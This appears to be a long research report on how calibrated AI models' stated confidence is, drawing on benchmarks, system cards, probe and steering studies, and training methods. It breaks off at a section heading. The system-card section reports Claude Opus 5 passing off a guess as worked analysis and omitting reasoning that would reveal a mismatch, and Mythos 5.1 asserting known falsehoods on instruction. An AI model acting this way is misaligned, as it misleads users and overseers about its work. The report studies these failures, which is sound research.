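When a test asks for a probability next to a short answer, the best assistants give numbers that are roughly right, while several others score worse than someone who guesses and admits it. Most people never ask for a probability, and without that request, assistants differ greatly in how often they admit that they don't know. When one of the strongest models of late 2026 doesn't answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time and abstains otherwise. An assistant can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

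### When a test asks for a number

ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, measures stated numbers directly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions without help from a language model, and they keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them. There are fifty questions of each of four kinds:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone drops it into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table
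- calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option
- word lookups, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel
- "unknowable" questions, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times, each time giving a probability from 0 to 100. A refusal counted as a random guess at 25%, because leaving refusals out would have made the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better than they were. One human volunteer took the same test with internet access and one minute per question.

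The table shows eight of the models and the volunteer. The last column gives the Brier score each would have got by stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. This score equals accuracy multiplied by the error rate.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for always stating average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
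| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored slightly better than the volunteer, but their scores varied between runs by more than that difference. One person in a hurry is also weak evidence of how well people do. Still, an ECE of 0.07 on questions designed to provoke overconfidence is a good result.

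Five of the fifteen models had worse Brier scores than the 0.1875 that calibrated guessing among four options would score (lower is better). But even a well-calibrated model can do worse than guessing. A model that is right half the time and states 50% scores 0.25, while a guesser scores lower partly because its failures are so predictable. A fairer baseline is the score each model would get by stating its own average accuracy for every answer. Claude Opus 4.1 does worse than guessing but comfortably beats this baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro only matches it, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite do worse, so for those two a single fixed percentage would have been more accurate than the confidence they stated.

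Of the two leaders, Claude Opus 4.6 improved on its fixed percentage by 0.079 in the same comparison, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 0.040. Claude's score depends more than Gemini's on varying its confidence sensibly from one answer to the next, and less on getting answers right. Claude's stated probabilities covered the whole range, and its answers were correct more often when the probability was higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated nearly all its probabilities either near 25% or above 80%, with little relation to whether its answers were right.

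Anthropic's models improved with each release. Opus's Brier score fell from 0.191 (version 4.1) to 0.149 (4.5) and then 0.103 (4.6), and Sonnet's fell from 0.251 to 0.183 and then 0.145. Some of this improvement comes from higher accuracy, but the newest version in each line also had the lowest ECE. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, however, did far worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but was slightly worse at high effort (0.121).

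The best models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They usually stated 25%, the figure for a pure guess, but were right more often than that, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. Refusals complicate the results for OpenAI's models, because GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of all questions. Most refusals came on the word lookups, where models usually objected to reproducing copyrighted text, so these refusals are weak evidence of how sure the models were.

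Stronger models have since come out, including those announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The trend at Anthropic suggests its new models would do better on ConfidenceBench, but the Flash-Lite result is a reason not to assume so.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Calibration depends on how difficult the questions are, which a single score hides. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, on six sets of questions, and registered their main analyses in advance. The models were overconfident by nine points on average, but overconfidence was greatest on the difficult sets, and nearly all the models were underconfident on the easiest ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s.

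GPT-4o is an extreme case. On science questions, its stated confidence averaged 92% and it got 97% right. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, it averaged 86% and got only 36% right. Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 84% on reading comprehension and got 98% right, but averaged 81% on the logic puzzles and got 42% right. When Sonnet 3.7 stated about 80%, its answer could therefore have been almost certainly right or more likely wrong than right. These gaps are too large to be noise, even though only 86 logic puzzles remained after the researchers removed those that some model had failed to answer in a usable form.

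The choice of questions can therefore make a badly calibrated model look well calibrated. If a developer had tested GPT-4o on nine of the science questions for every logic puzzle, its average confidence and its accuracy would both have been about 91%. Subtracting nine points from every stated number would not fix the miscalibration, because it would worsen the underconfidence on easy questions and barely reduce the overconfidence on the logic puzzles.

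The likely cause is that a model's confidence responds less to difficulty than its accuracy does, so its confidence is too low on easy questions and too high on hard ones. To test this, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which varies the difficulty of a question without changing its subject. Each question gives the model an American's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability for any guess, so the researchers can check each stated number individually. This is impossible with ordinary questions, where a single answer is just right or wrong.

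For guesses within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%. For guesses within twenty years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, while the real probability was 92.0%.

Models marketed as reasoning models did much better than ordinary chat models.

| LifeEval results | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance that the guess was right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
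| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Growth of overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Correlation of stated confidence with real probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Both groups guessed about equally well, so the difference lies almost entirely in their confidence. The fourth row gives the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which would be 0 if confidence followed difficulty perfectly and about 1 if confidence did not change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 did worst, with a slope of 0.996. Its confidence averaged about 80% and hardly changed with difficulty.

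The reasoning models did well partly because they recalled public life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning for signs of these tables, and it found strong evidence in more than 70% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had such evidence in only one response but still had an ECE of 0.040, so reasoning seems to help even without the tables.

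Good calibration is also easier on LifeEval than on most questions, because the wording shows how hard each question is. A one-year window, for example, is clearly harder to hit than a twenty-year one. A question about an obscure battle has no such clue in its wording, and Zeng and colleagues found that reasoning did little to improve calibration on factual questions of that kind.

Good results on LifeEval did not carry over to other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.06 on LifeEval but 0.45 on HaluEval, a set of ready-made answers of which about half are false. Its stated confidence on HaluEval averaged 96%, but only 52% of the answers were correct. OpenAI's o3 stated 54% on the same answers and had an ECE of 0.02. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own earlier one, so the "ownership bias" that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe may have contributed to Sonnet 4's result.

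### How much depends on the measurement

Two researchers can also reach different conclusions from the same answers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked five small open models for a best guess and a probability on four sets of questions. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when they measured its token probability. One version used the bare question, and another used the full original prompt.

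Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probabilities did worse when measured after the bare question (0.568) and better when measured after the original prompt (0.757). The choice of prompt also changed which measure was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Published studies disagree about which measure is more accurate, and details such as the choice of prompt may be part of the reason.

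Measured overconfidence also depends on the rule for marking answers. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. When they required an exact match instead, accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points on average, excluding one question set unsuited to exact matching. The models' stated confidence did not change, so their measured overconfidence rose by the same amount.

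Stated confidence depends on how the answer is worded. In a further experiment, Kim and Kang replaced the model's guess with an answer they chose and had the model write only the probability. On trivia questions, models stated 11 points more confidence in the standard form of a correct answer than in another accepted name for the same thing, as "JFK" is for John F. Kennedy. The models also used the standard form much more often in their own answers.

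Across all the question sets, the models' stated confidence in a correct answer was only 6 points higher than in a plausible wrong answer taken from another model, and in 22% of the pairs it was lower. The models did recognize answers that belonged to a different question, and gave those 18% on average. The small gap between correct and plausible wrong answers is a problem for anyone who pastes a claim into a chat and asks how likely it is to be true, at least with models of this size.

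These models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and their stated confidence was poorly calibrated throughout, with an average ECE of 0.433. The leading models in ConfidenceBench did far better, though on different, multiple-choice questions. Kim and Kang repeated the token-probability comparison on models with up to 72 billion parameters and found the same dependence on the prompt, but they did not test closed commercial models. Their results still give reason to distrust small differences between studies that used different prompts or marking rules.

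### When nobody asks for a number

In ordinary chat, the clearest sign of doubt that an assistant can give is to say that it doesn't know. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do this. It covers 41 topics, and models must answer from memory, without searching the web. Each response counts as correct, incorrect or an abstention. If a model gives $W$ wrong answers and abstains $A$ times, its "hallucination rate" is

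$$H=\frac{W}{W+A}.$$

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model either got wrong or abstained from answering.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. But when GPT-6.2 Astra lacked the correct answer, it guessed more often than it abstained. In late October, Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

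General ability doesn't explain these differences. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60 and 59 on Artificial Analysis' overall performance index, yet Gemini guessed on 11% of the questions it missed and Claude on 50%. Training is a more likely explanation. Google seems to have taught its newest models to decline when unsure, and other developers could presumably do the same. OpenAI's models may already have improved somewhat, since LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra : les évaluateurs indépendants tempèrent les affirmations d'OpenAI* (2026) reported a significant drop in hallucinations for an earlier model in the series.

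The hallucination rate differs from the share of a model's answers that are false, and an assistant can have a lower rate but a larger share of false answers. Suppose one assistant gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%, and a quarter of the answers it gives are false. Another gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 60. Its hallucination rate is 25%, but half of its answers are false. A person who got an answer from the second assistant would have more reason to check it, even though that assistant abstains more readily.

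However, a very low rate does limit how many wrong answers a model gives. At a rate of 4%, Gemini 4 Argon can't have answered more than 4% of all the questions wrongly, however much it knew. But the rate doesn't show how many correct answers the model withheld. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%, and the simulation by Yona, Geva and Matias showed that even a well-calibrated model may have to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors. To tell whether a low rate comes from good self-knowledge or excessive caution, one also has to know how many questions the model answered correctly.

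The three grades also don't capture partial confidence. A wrong answer that begins "I'm not sure, but it may be" counts the same as a wrong answer stated as fact. The hallucination rate therefore measures abstention rather than calibration, and it can't show whether an assistant hedges the answers it gives.

### What developers report

Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes results on the public questions of AA-Omniscience. Anthropic uses a different summary score, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, and Opus 5 scored 0.49. Its accuracy was 11% higher than Claude Opus 4.8's, and its rate of wrong answers was 6% higher. If these are percentage points, its abstention rate was 17 points lower, and about a third of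 the additional answers were wrong.

The next release showed the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports a net score of 0.57. This is about the same as the earlier Mythos 5's score, but the new model gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and abstained less often. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so under the rule from Kalai and colleagues, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model can therefore give users more false answers without lowering its score.

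The more revealing evidence in the Opus 5 card comes from Anthropic's review of the model's behavior during training. Claude models summarized about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of reinforcement learning and read around 400 in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims. The clearest worrying pattern, mostly in mathematics, was that the model gave confident final answers that its own written reasoning did not support.

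In one episode, the model was given a visual puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its private reasoning, it described B as the usual answer to this kind of puzzle and chose it as a guess. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges, as if it had worked this out. This was worse than answering "B" without saying it was a guess, because the invented analysis gave the user a reason to trust the answer.

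In another episode, the model had to score how likely a piece of software was to compile. It reached 0.85 several times in its reasoning, then gave a score of 0.82 without explaining the change. The difference is trivial, but it shows that the number a user sees can differ from the one the model reached in its reasoning.

Anthropic calls the number of confident but unsupported answers surprising but does not give a rate. Training also differs from ordinary use because it can reward guessing. In monitored use inside the company, fewer than 0.01% of responses seriously misrepresented how the model had reached its answer. In one, Opus 5 calculated 3,300 for a multiple-choice question that did not offer that figure, chose 3,600, and left out the line of working that would have exposed the mismatch. This kind of monitoring detects misrepresented work but would not necessarily detect sincere overconfidence.

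The Opus 5 card includes a test called "Overconfidence", but it involves no stated confidence and no factual questions from users. It covers one narrow situation that is useful to test in a model that operates computers. A colleague gives the model a faulty command for unfamiliar software, then asks for something similar. The test measures whether the model reads the documentation before running anything or guesses the syntax. Opus 5 came close to the maximum score and beat all earlier Claude models.

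MASK, another test in both cards, measures whether a model contradicts its stated belief when the user or the developer's instructions push it to. Opus 5 did better than most earlier Claude models. Mythos 5.1 did worse than the other Claude models released since April because, when it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed instructions to assert things it recognized as false, such as that the moon landing was faked. MASK does not measure calibration, but if a company's instructions can get an assistant to assert a claim it recognizes as false, they could probably also get it to sound surer than it is.

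In April, Anthropic had also tested Claude Mythos Preview on factual questions in several languages and on questions that rest on a false premise. These are sensible tests of honesty, but none of those in the Opus 5 card compares a probability stated by the model with how often the model is right. ConfidenceBench shows that an outside group can do this for fifteen models with about 9,000 queries.

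### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all of these results come from short questions with one correct answer, which are convenient because a program can grade them. But people also ask assistants to interpret a lease, compare two treatments or plan a business. Answers to these requests are several paragraphs long, mix facts with judgment, and may be partly right.

The tests also leave out parts of normal conversation. ConfidenceBench and the study by Michael and colleagues require replies in a fixed, machine-readable format. Michael and colleagues dropped the only 54 replies that said "maybe" or "I'm not sure" instead, because they had not planned how to score them. That was reasonable for a study of numerical confidence, but these replies were the closest to how assistants express doubt in ordinary chat. AA-Omniscience forbids web search, which many assistants now use to check facts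 before answering.

The hard-easy effect makes it difficult to predict how accurate stated confidence would be for ordinary users. If most of their questions are easy, assistants may be well calibrated or even underconfident on average, but still badly overconfident on the few hard questions where a warning matters most. The published averages don't measure this, because ordinary users would ask a different mix of questions from the one researchers chose.

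The best available evidence on open-ended work is informal. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic gave early versions to its staff and to outside testers. Both groups complained of overconfident claims, which were sometimes based on data the model had made up and were often followed by a retraction. Staff described some of the retractions as theatrical. These are impressions from people who were looking for faults, and Anthropic notes that not all the feedback matched its measurements, but some measurements did support this complaint. When Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of Opus 5's system card with internal records, Mythos 5 reported that the draft understated internal figures on how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later withdrew them. Anthropic revised the text and plans to develop new ways of measuring overconfidence.

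## Do models have a better estimate of their own reliability than the one they state?

A language model's stated confidence often leaves out information in its activations about whether its answers are right. If a model has a good internal estimate but states a different one, the fault lies in reporting, and a developer could fix it without giving the model any new knowledge. Claude Opus 5 made this kind of error when it presented its guess at the cube puzzle as worked out. Changing the wording won't help a model that has no good internal estimate. Studies of smaller models suggest that fixing the reporting would solve only part of the problem.

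### Reading and changing a signal inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These numbers are the model's activations, and researchers treat the list as a vector $h$. A linear probe is a weighted sum of them:

$$\hat q = w\cdot h + b.$$

To train a probe for accuracy, researchers run the model on questions with known answers and record $h$ for each. They choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $\hat q$ matches how often the model was right as closely as possible. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information about accuracy, and $w$ gives its direction.

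A probe shows that information is present, but the model may make no use of it. Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model writes. Researchers average the activations from cases where the model states high confidence, subtract the average from cases where it states low confidence, and get a vector $v$. They then add a multiple of it while the model is writing:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

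If the stated number rises and falls with $\alpha$, the direction influences stated confidence. The same step changes the accuracy probe's reading by $\alpha\,(w\cdot v)$, which is zero when $w$ and $v$ are at right angles. Cosine similarity measures the angle between them, where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

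The strongest claim that models have a good estimate and fail to report it comes from Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on mathematics problems, MMLU, trivia and common misconceptions. To measure accuracy, they had each model attempt each question 50 times. A probe predicted the share of right answers from the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5, the predictions correlated with the actual success rates at 0.80.

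A separate probe predicted the confidence that the model stated. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles, so the two signals are about as unrelated as two random directions would be. Miao and Ungar also looked for a broader overlap by comparing sets of ten directions for each signal. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 degrees for random sets.

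The relationship also depended on the prompt. A related comparison of directions gave a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its chance of solving a problem, but as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked it to solve the problem afterwards. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem gets mistaken for confidence. But their prompt asked for the rating first, so the written solution can't have caused the reversal.

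Steering moved Llama's average stated confidence on the mathematics problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%, depending on $\alpha$. Vectors taken from base models also worked on the fine-tuned versions, so fine-tuning had not erased the direction.

Miao and Ungar then combined the two tools. For each question, they used the probe to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly, then chose the value of $\alpha$ that would make the model state roughly that number. The table gives the ECE on the mathematics problems, the only set for which they report this test.

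| Model | Ordinary stated confidence | Steered to match the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The ECE fell by a factor of 3 to 11, but the method takes a lot of computation because each final figure is the average of 50 stated numbers, produced separately from the answer. That figure also estimates the model's chance of getting the question right, rather than the chance that the particular answer a user sees is correct.

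The steered number gets its accuracy from the probe, which was trained on answers marked right or wrong. A developer could display the probe's estimate beside the answer and skip the steering. The experiment therefore shows that the activations contain a useful estimate and that steering can make the stated number match it, but not that the model can learn to report the estimate unaided.

### Where the stated number comes from

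A model might compute its confidence only when asked, or automatically as it answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the computation is automatic, mainly in Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions. The line break right after the answer mattered most. Steering at that token changed the confidence the model stated later, while steering at the next token had no effect.

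They also copied the activations at the line break from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. When they blocked the model's attention to the question and answer while it produced the number, its output changed no more than in a control test. The model seems to compute the estimate just after answering, store it, and retrieve it when asked.

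The stored estimate is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question. Yet the stated confidence was no better at detecting errors (AUROC 0.71) than the average token probability of the answer (0.75).

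*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) offers an explanation. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, answered questions and stated their confidence. Later each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC.

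Some difference is expected if the model abstains whenever its confidence is low. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain, in the four models tested without step-by-step reasoning. The remainder still predicted whether the model would answer or abstain (median AUROC of 0.64 for confidence stated in words), but it did not predict correctness (0.49, about chance). Stated confidence seems to partly measure how willing the model is to commit to an answer.

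The same study casts doubt on the idea that a model always has a more accurate estimate than the one it states. In Gemma 4 31B, a linear probe at the position just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Combining the model's stated confidence with its token probabilities predicted correctness about as well. The probe therefore found little additional information about correctness at the point where confidence seems to form, though a better estimate might exist elsewhere in the network or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

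In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) located the parts of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B that push stated confidence up. They took wrong answers that the model had stated with high confidence, replaced each with the true answer, and traced which components accounted for the resulting fall in confidence. A small group in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the fall, and largely the same group appeared on different question sets. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, removed about three-quarters of the model's preference for high confidence numbers over low ones.

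These components seem to raise confidence in whatever answer the model itself gave, and they do not detect whether that answer is true. For example, Qwen answered "architect" to a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, when the right answer was "politician". Across such cases, replacing Qwen's answer with the right one lowered confidence, and replacing it with a plausible wrong answer like "priest" or an absurd one like "board game" lowered it nearly as much.

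Steering ten of these components cut Llama's ECE on one set of factual questions from 0.570 to 0.020. On MMLU the gains were smaller, and Qwen's Brier score improved only from 0.310 to 0.263. Qwen answered 62.5% of those questions correctly, so stating 62.5% every time would have scored better, at 0.234. Zhao and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which fits a curve to marked answers and uses it to correct each stated number. It gave a lower ECE than steering the components in all four of their comparisons. A developer who only wants a lower average error can therefore correct the stated numbers without changing anything inside the network.

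### What a probe detects

A probe for accuracy might detect something private to the model, such as a failed attempt to recall a fact, or it might only detect that a question is hard. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities by predicting one model's errors from another model's activations, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On ordinary test sets, the other model's activations usually predicted a model's errors about as well as its own did.

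Models tend to fail on the same questions, which could hide any private signal. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave an advantage of about 5%. They gave no advantage in mathematics, where Miao and Ungar report their improvement in calibration, so Miao and Ungar's probe may have worked mostly by recognizing hard problems.

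An estimate based on difficulty is still valuable to a user, whether or not it counts as self-knowledge, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) tested whether four models with up to 14 billion parameters could make this distinction. Each model answered every question eight times, and Lu kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. The model then judged whether a given one of its answers was correct.

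Lu examined right answers that the model judged wrong and wrong answers that it judged right. A probe that detects correctness should score the right answers higher, but directions fitted to correctness often scored the wrong answers higher. This happened in all eight comparisons when Lu fitted a direction on mathematics and tested it on questions about films, or the reverse. In these cases the internal signal repeats the mistake the model would make if asked directly. Lu selected the cases because correctness and self-judgment disagreed, so they don't show how often this happens, but they are also the cases where a user most needs an independent check.

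### Training a model to state its internal estimate

If an internal signal is useful, a developer might train the model to state it, removing the need for probes or repeated sampling. Cacioli (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered study, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Before this training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a probe on its last layer reached 0.805.

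Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set a confidence target based on how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model to give its most common answer followed by the target, using only questions whose most common answer was correct to avoid teaching it falsehoods. The training failed, with AUROC falling to 0.509 and accuracy falling from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model could do well in training by always stating a high number.

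After seeing this result, Cacioli removed the filter and trained again. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at chance, so the improvement came from the targets. But the retrained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Its answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time and those at 5% were right 22.3% of the time, so both confidence levels were off by more than 17 points. Accuracy on trivia was again about 7.5 points lower than before training. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. These results come from a single training run of one small model, and Cacioli presents them as exploratory.

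The training targets also contained information beyond the model's own uncertainty. They were based on counts of correct answers, which require an answer key, whereas sampling consistency only measures whether the model's answers agree. The improvement therefore shows that a model can learn from having its answers graded, but is weaker evidence that it can learn to state uncertainty it already represented.

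In *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) made two copies of each response to a multiple-choice question. One kept the model's stated confidence, and the other replaced it with the token probability of the chosen option. They then used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the second copy. This method aims at faithful calibration, since it doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

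Training narrowed the average gap between stated confidence and token probability in only one of three models, Gemma 2 9B, where it fell from 9.9 to 5.0 points. Both measures were mostly above 90% before training, so the model may just have learned to state high numbers more regularly. In Mistral 7B, the gap grew from 23 to 49 points, and accuracy fell on all four test sets. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gap grew from 39 to 44 points, although accuracy improved.

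If a model's internal confidence is inaccurate, stating it exactly would reproduce the error. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) measured the probabilities that five open models gave to their answers or, on open-ended questions, to "Yes" when asked whether their answer was correct. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81, but their average ECE ranged from 0.111 to 0.256. For Qwen3 4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, further training on correct examples cut the ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. The training covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the result doesn't show that the improvement extends to other tasks. A developer would have to calibrate the internal signal before teaching the model to state it.

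### New subjects, larger models and consistent errors

Probes often fail on subjects they weren't trained on, which is a problem for a chat assistant that gets questions on every subject. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* reports that probes transfer reasonably well between sets of questions in the same field, especially mathematics, but not consistently from factual questions to mathematics. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on a single task failed on others, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets did better. Steering has generalized more widely, since vectors made from mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on trivia and MMLU. But steering only changes the stated number, and a developer still needs a reliable estimate of what that number should be.

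Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest model with activation measurements had 32 billion. Only the developers of closed assistants can examine those assistants' activations. The gap between internal and stated confidence may be smaller in better models. On trivia, the difference in AUROC was 0.25 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.04 for Gemma 3 27B. This comparison is rough because the prompts differed and the internal signal was a probe in one case and token probabilities in the other. If the pattern holds, better reporting of internal confidence would help less in the assistants that most people use.

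Larger models may still make errors that are hard to distinguish from knowledge by their internal activations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers with no basis in what the model has learned from those based on a strong but misleading association. The second kind involves much the same internal processing as correct recall, so the activations mainly show whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. In reasoning tasks, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a probe for correctness detected near misses more often than errors caused by a lack of ability.

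An assistant that always names Sydney as Australia's capital would probably pass every internal check, even a probe, because its activations may resemble those of a true memory. Detecting the error requires information from outside the model, such as a web search or an answer key. A model can learn from marked answers which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, even if its own uncertainty doesn't reveal the error. Cacioli's model had failed all ten attempts at 36.5% of its training questions, and it began to state low confidence only after training on those failures.

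## Can training make a stated number match the model's accuracy?

Training can make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy closely on the kind of questions it trained on. On unfamiliar questions, training usually improves calibration, but stated confidence is often still far from accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and from short questions whose answers a program can grade.

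### Learning from labeled examples

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) began this line of research with *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They divided addition and subtraction problems into subtasks, for example by the number of digits, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on each. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples, each consisting of a question, GPT-3's answer and its accuracy on that subtask. If GPT-3 solved 30% of the problems in a subtask, they trained it to state 30% for all of them. These labels are crude because they ignore differences in difficulty within a subtask. Under the same scheme, 10 × 10 would get a low figure because GPT-3 failed most two-digit multiplications.

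Lin and colleagues tested the trained model on two new kinds of problem. On problems with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, much better than token probabilities (0.374) and a fixed percentage chosen on the training problems (0.341). On multiplication and division, the stated confidence scored 0.155, no better than the fixed percentage (0.153) and worse than token probabilities (0.104).

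GPT-3 was underconfident on the problems with several answers. Its median accuracy was 65% on those and 21% on the training problems, so it had learned to state confidence levels that suited harder problems. It also seemed to state only percentages that had appeared in its training labels. Lin and colleagues thought reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled, an approach later researchers used, but they trained on labeled examples because this was easier to implement with OpenAI's tools.

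### A reward for accuracy and calibration together

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states, so guessing costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

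$$R = z-(c-z)^2.$$

A right answer at 90% earns 0.99. A wrong answer at 90% earns −0.81, but at 10% it earns only −0.01.

To see what this reward encourages, suppose the model's answer has a true chance $p$ of being right. With probability $p$ the model earns $1-(1-c)^2$, and otherwise it earns $-c^2$. Its expected reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr]-(1-p)c^2 = 2pc-c^2 = p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $c=p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. With $p=0.6$, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, stating 100% scores 0.20, and stating 30% scores 0.27.

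When the confidence is accurate, the expected reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0, which is less than the expected reward for any answer that has some chance of being right and is given with accurate confidence.

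### Three training experiments

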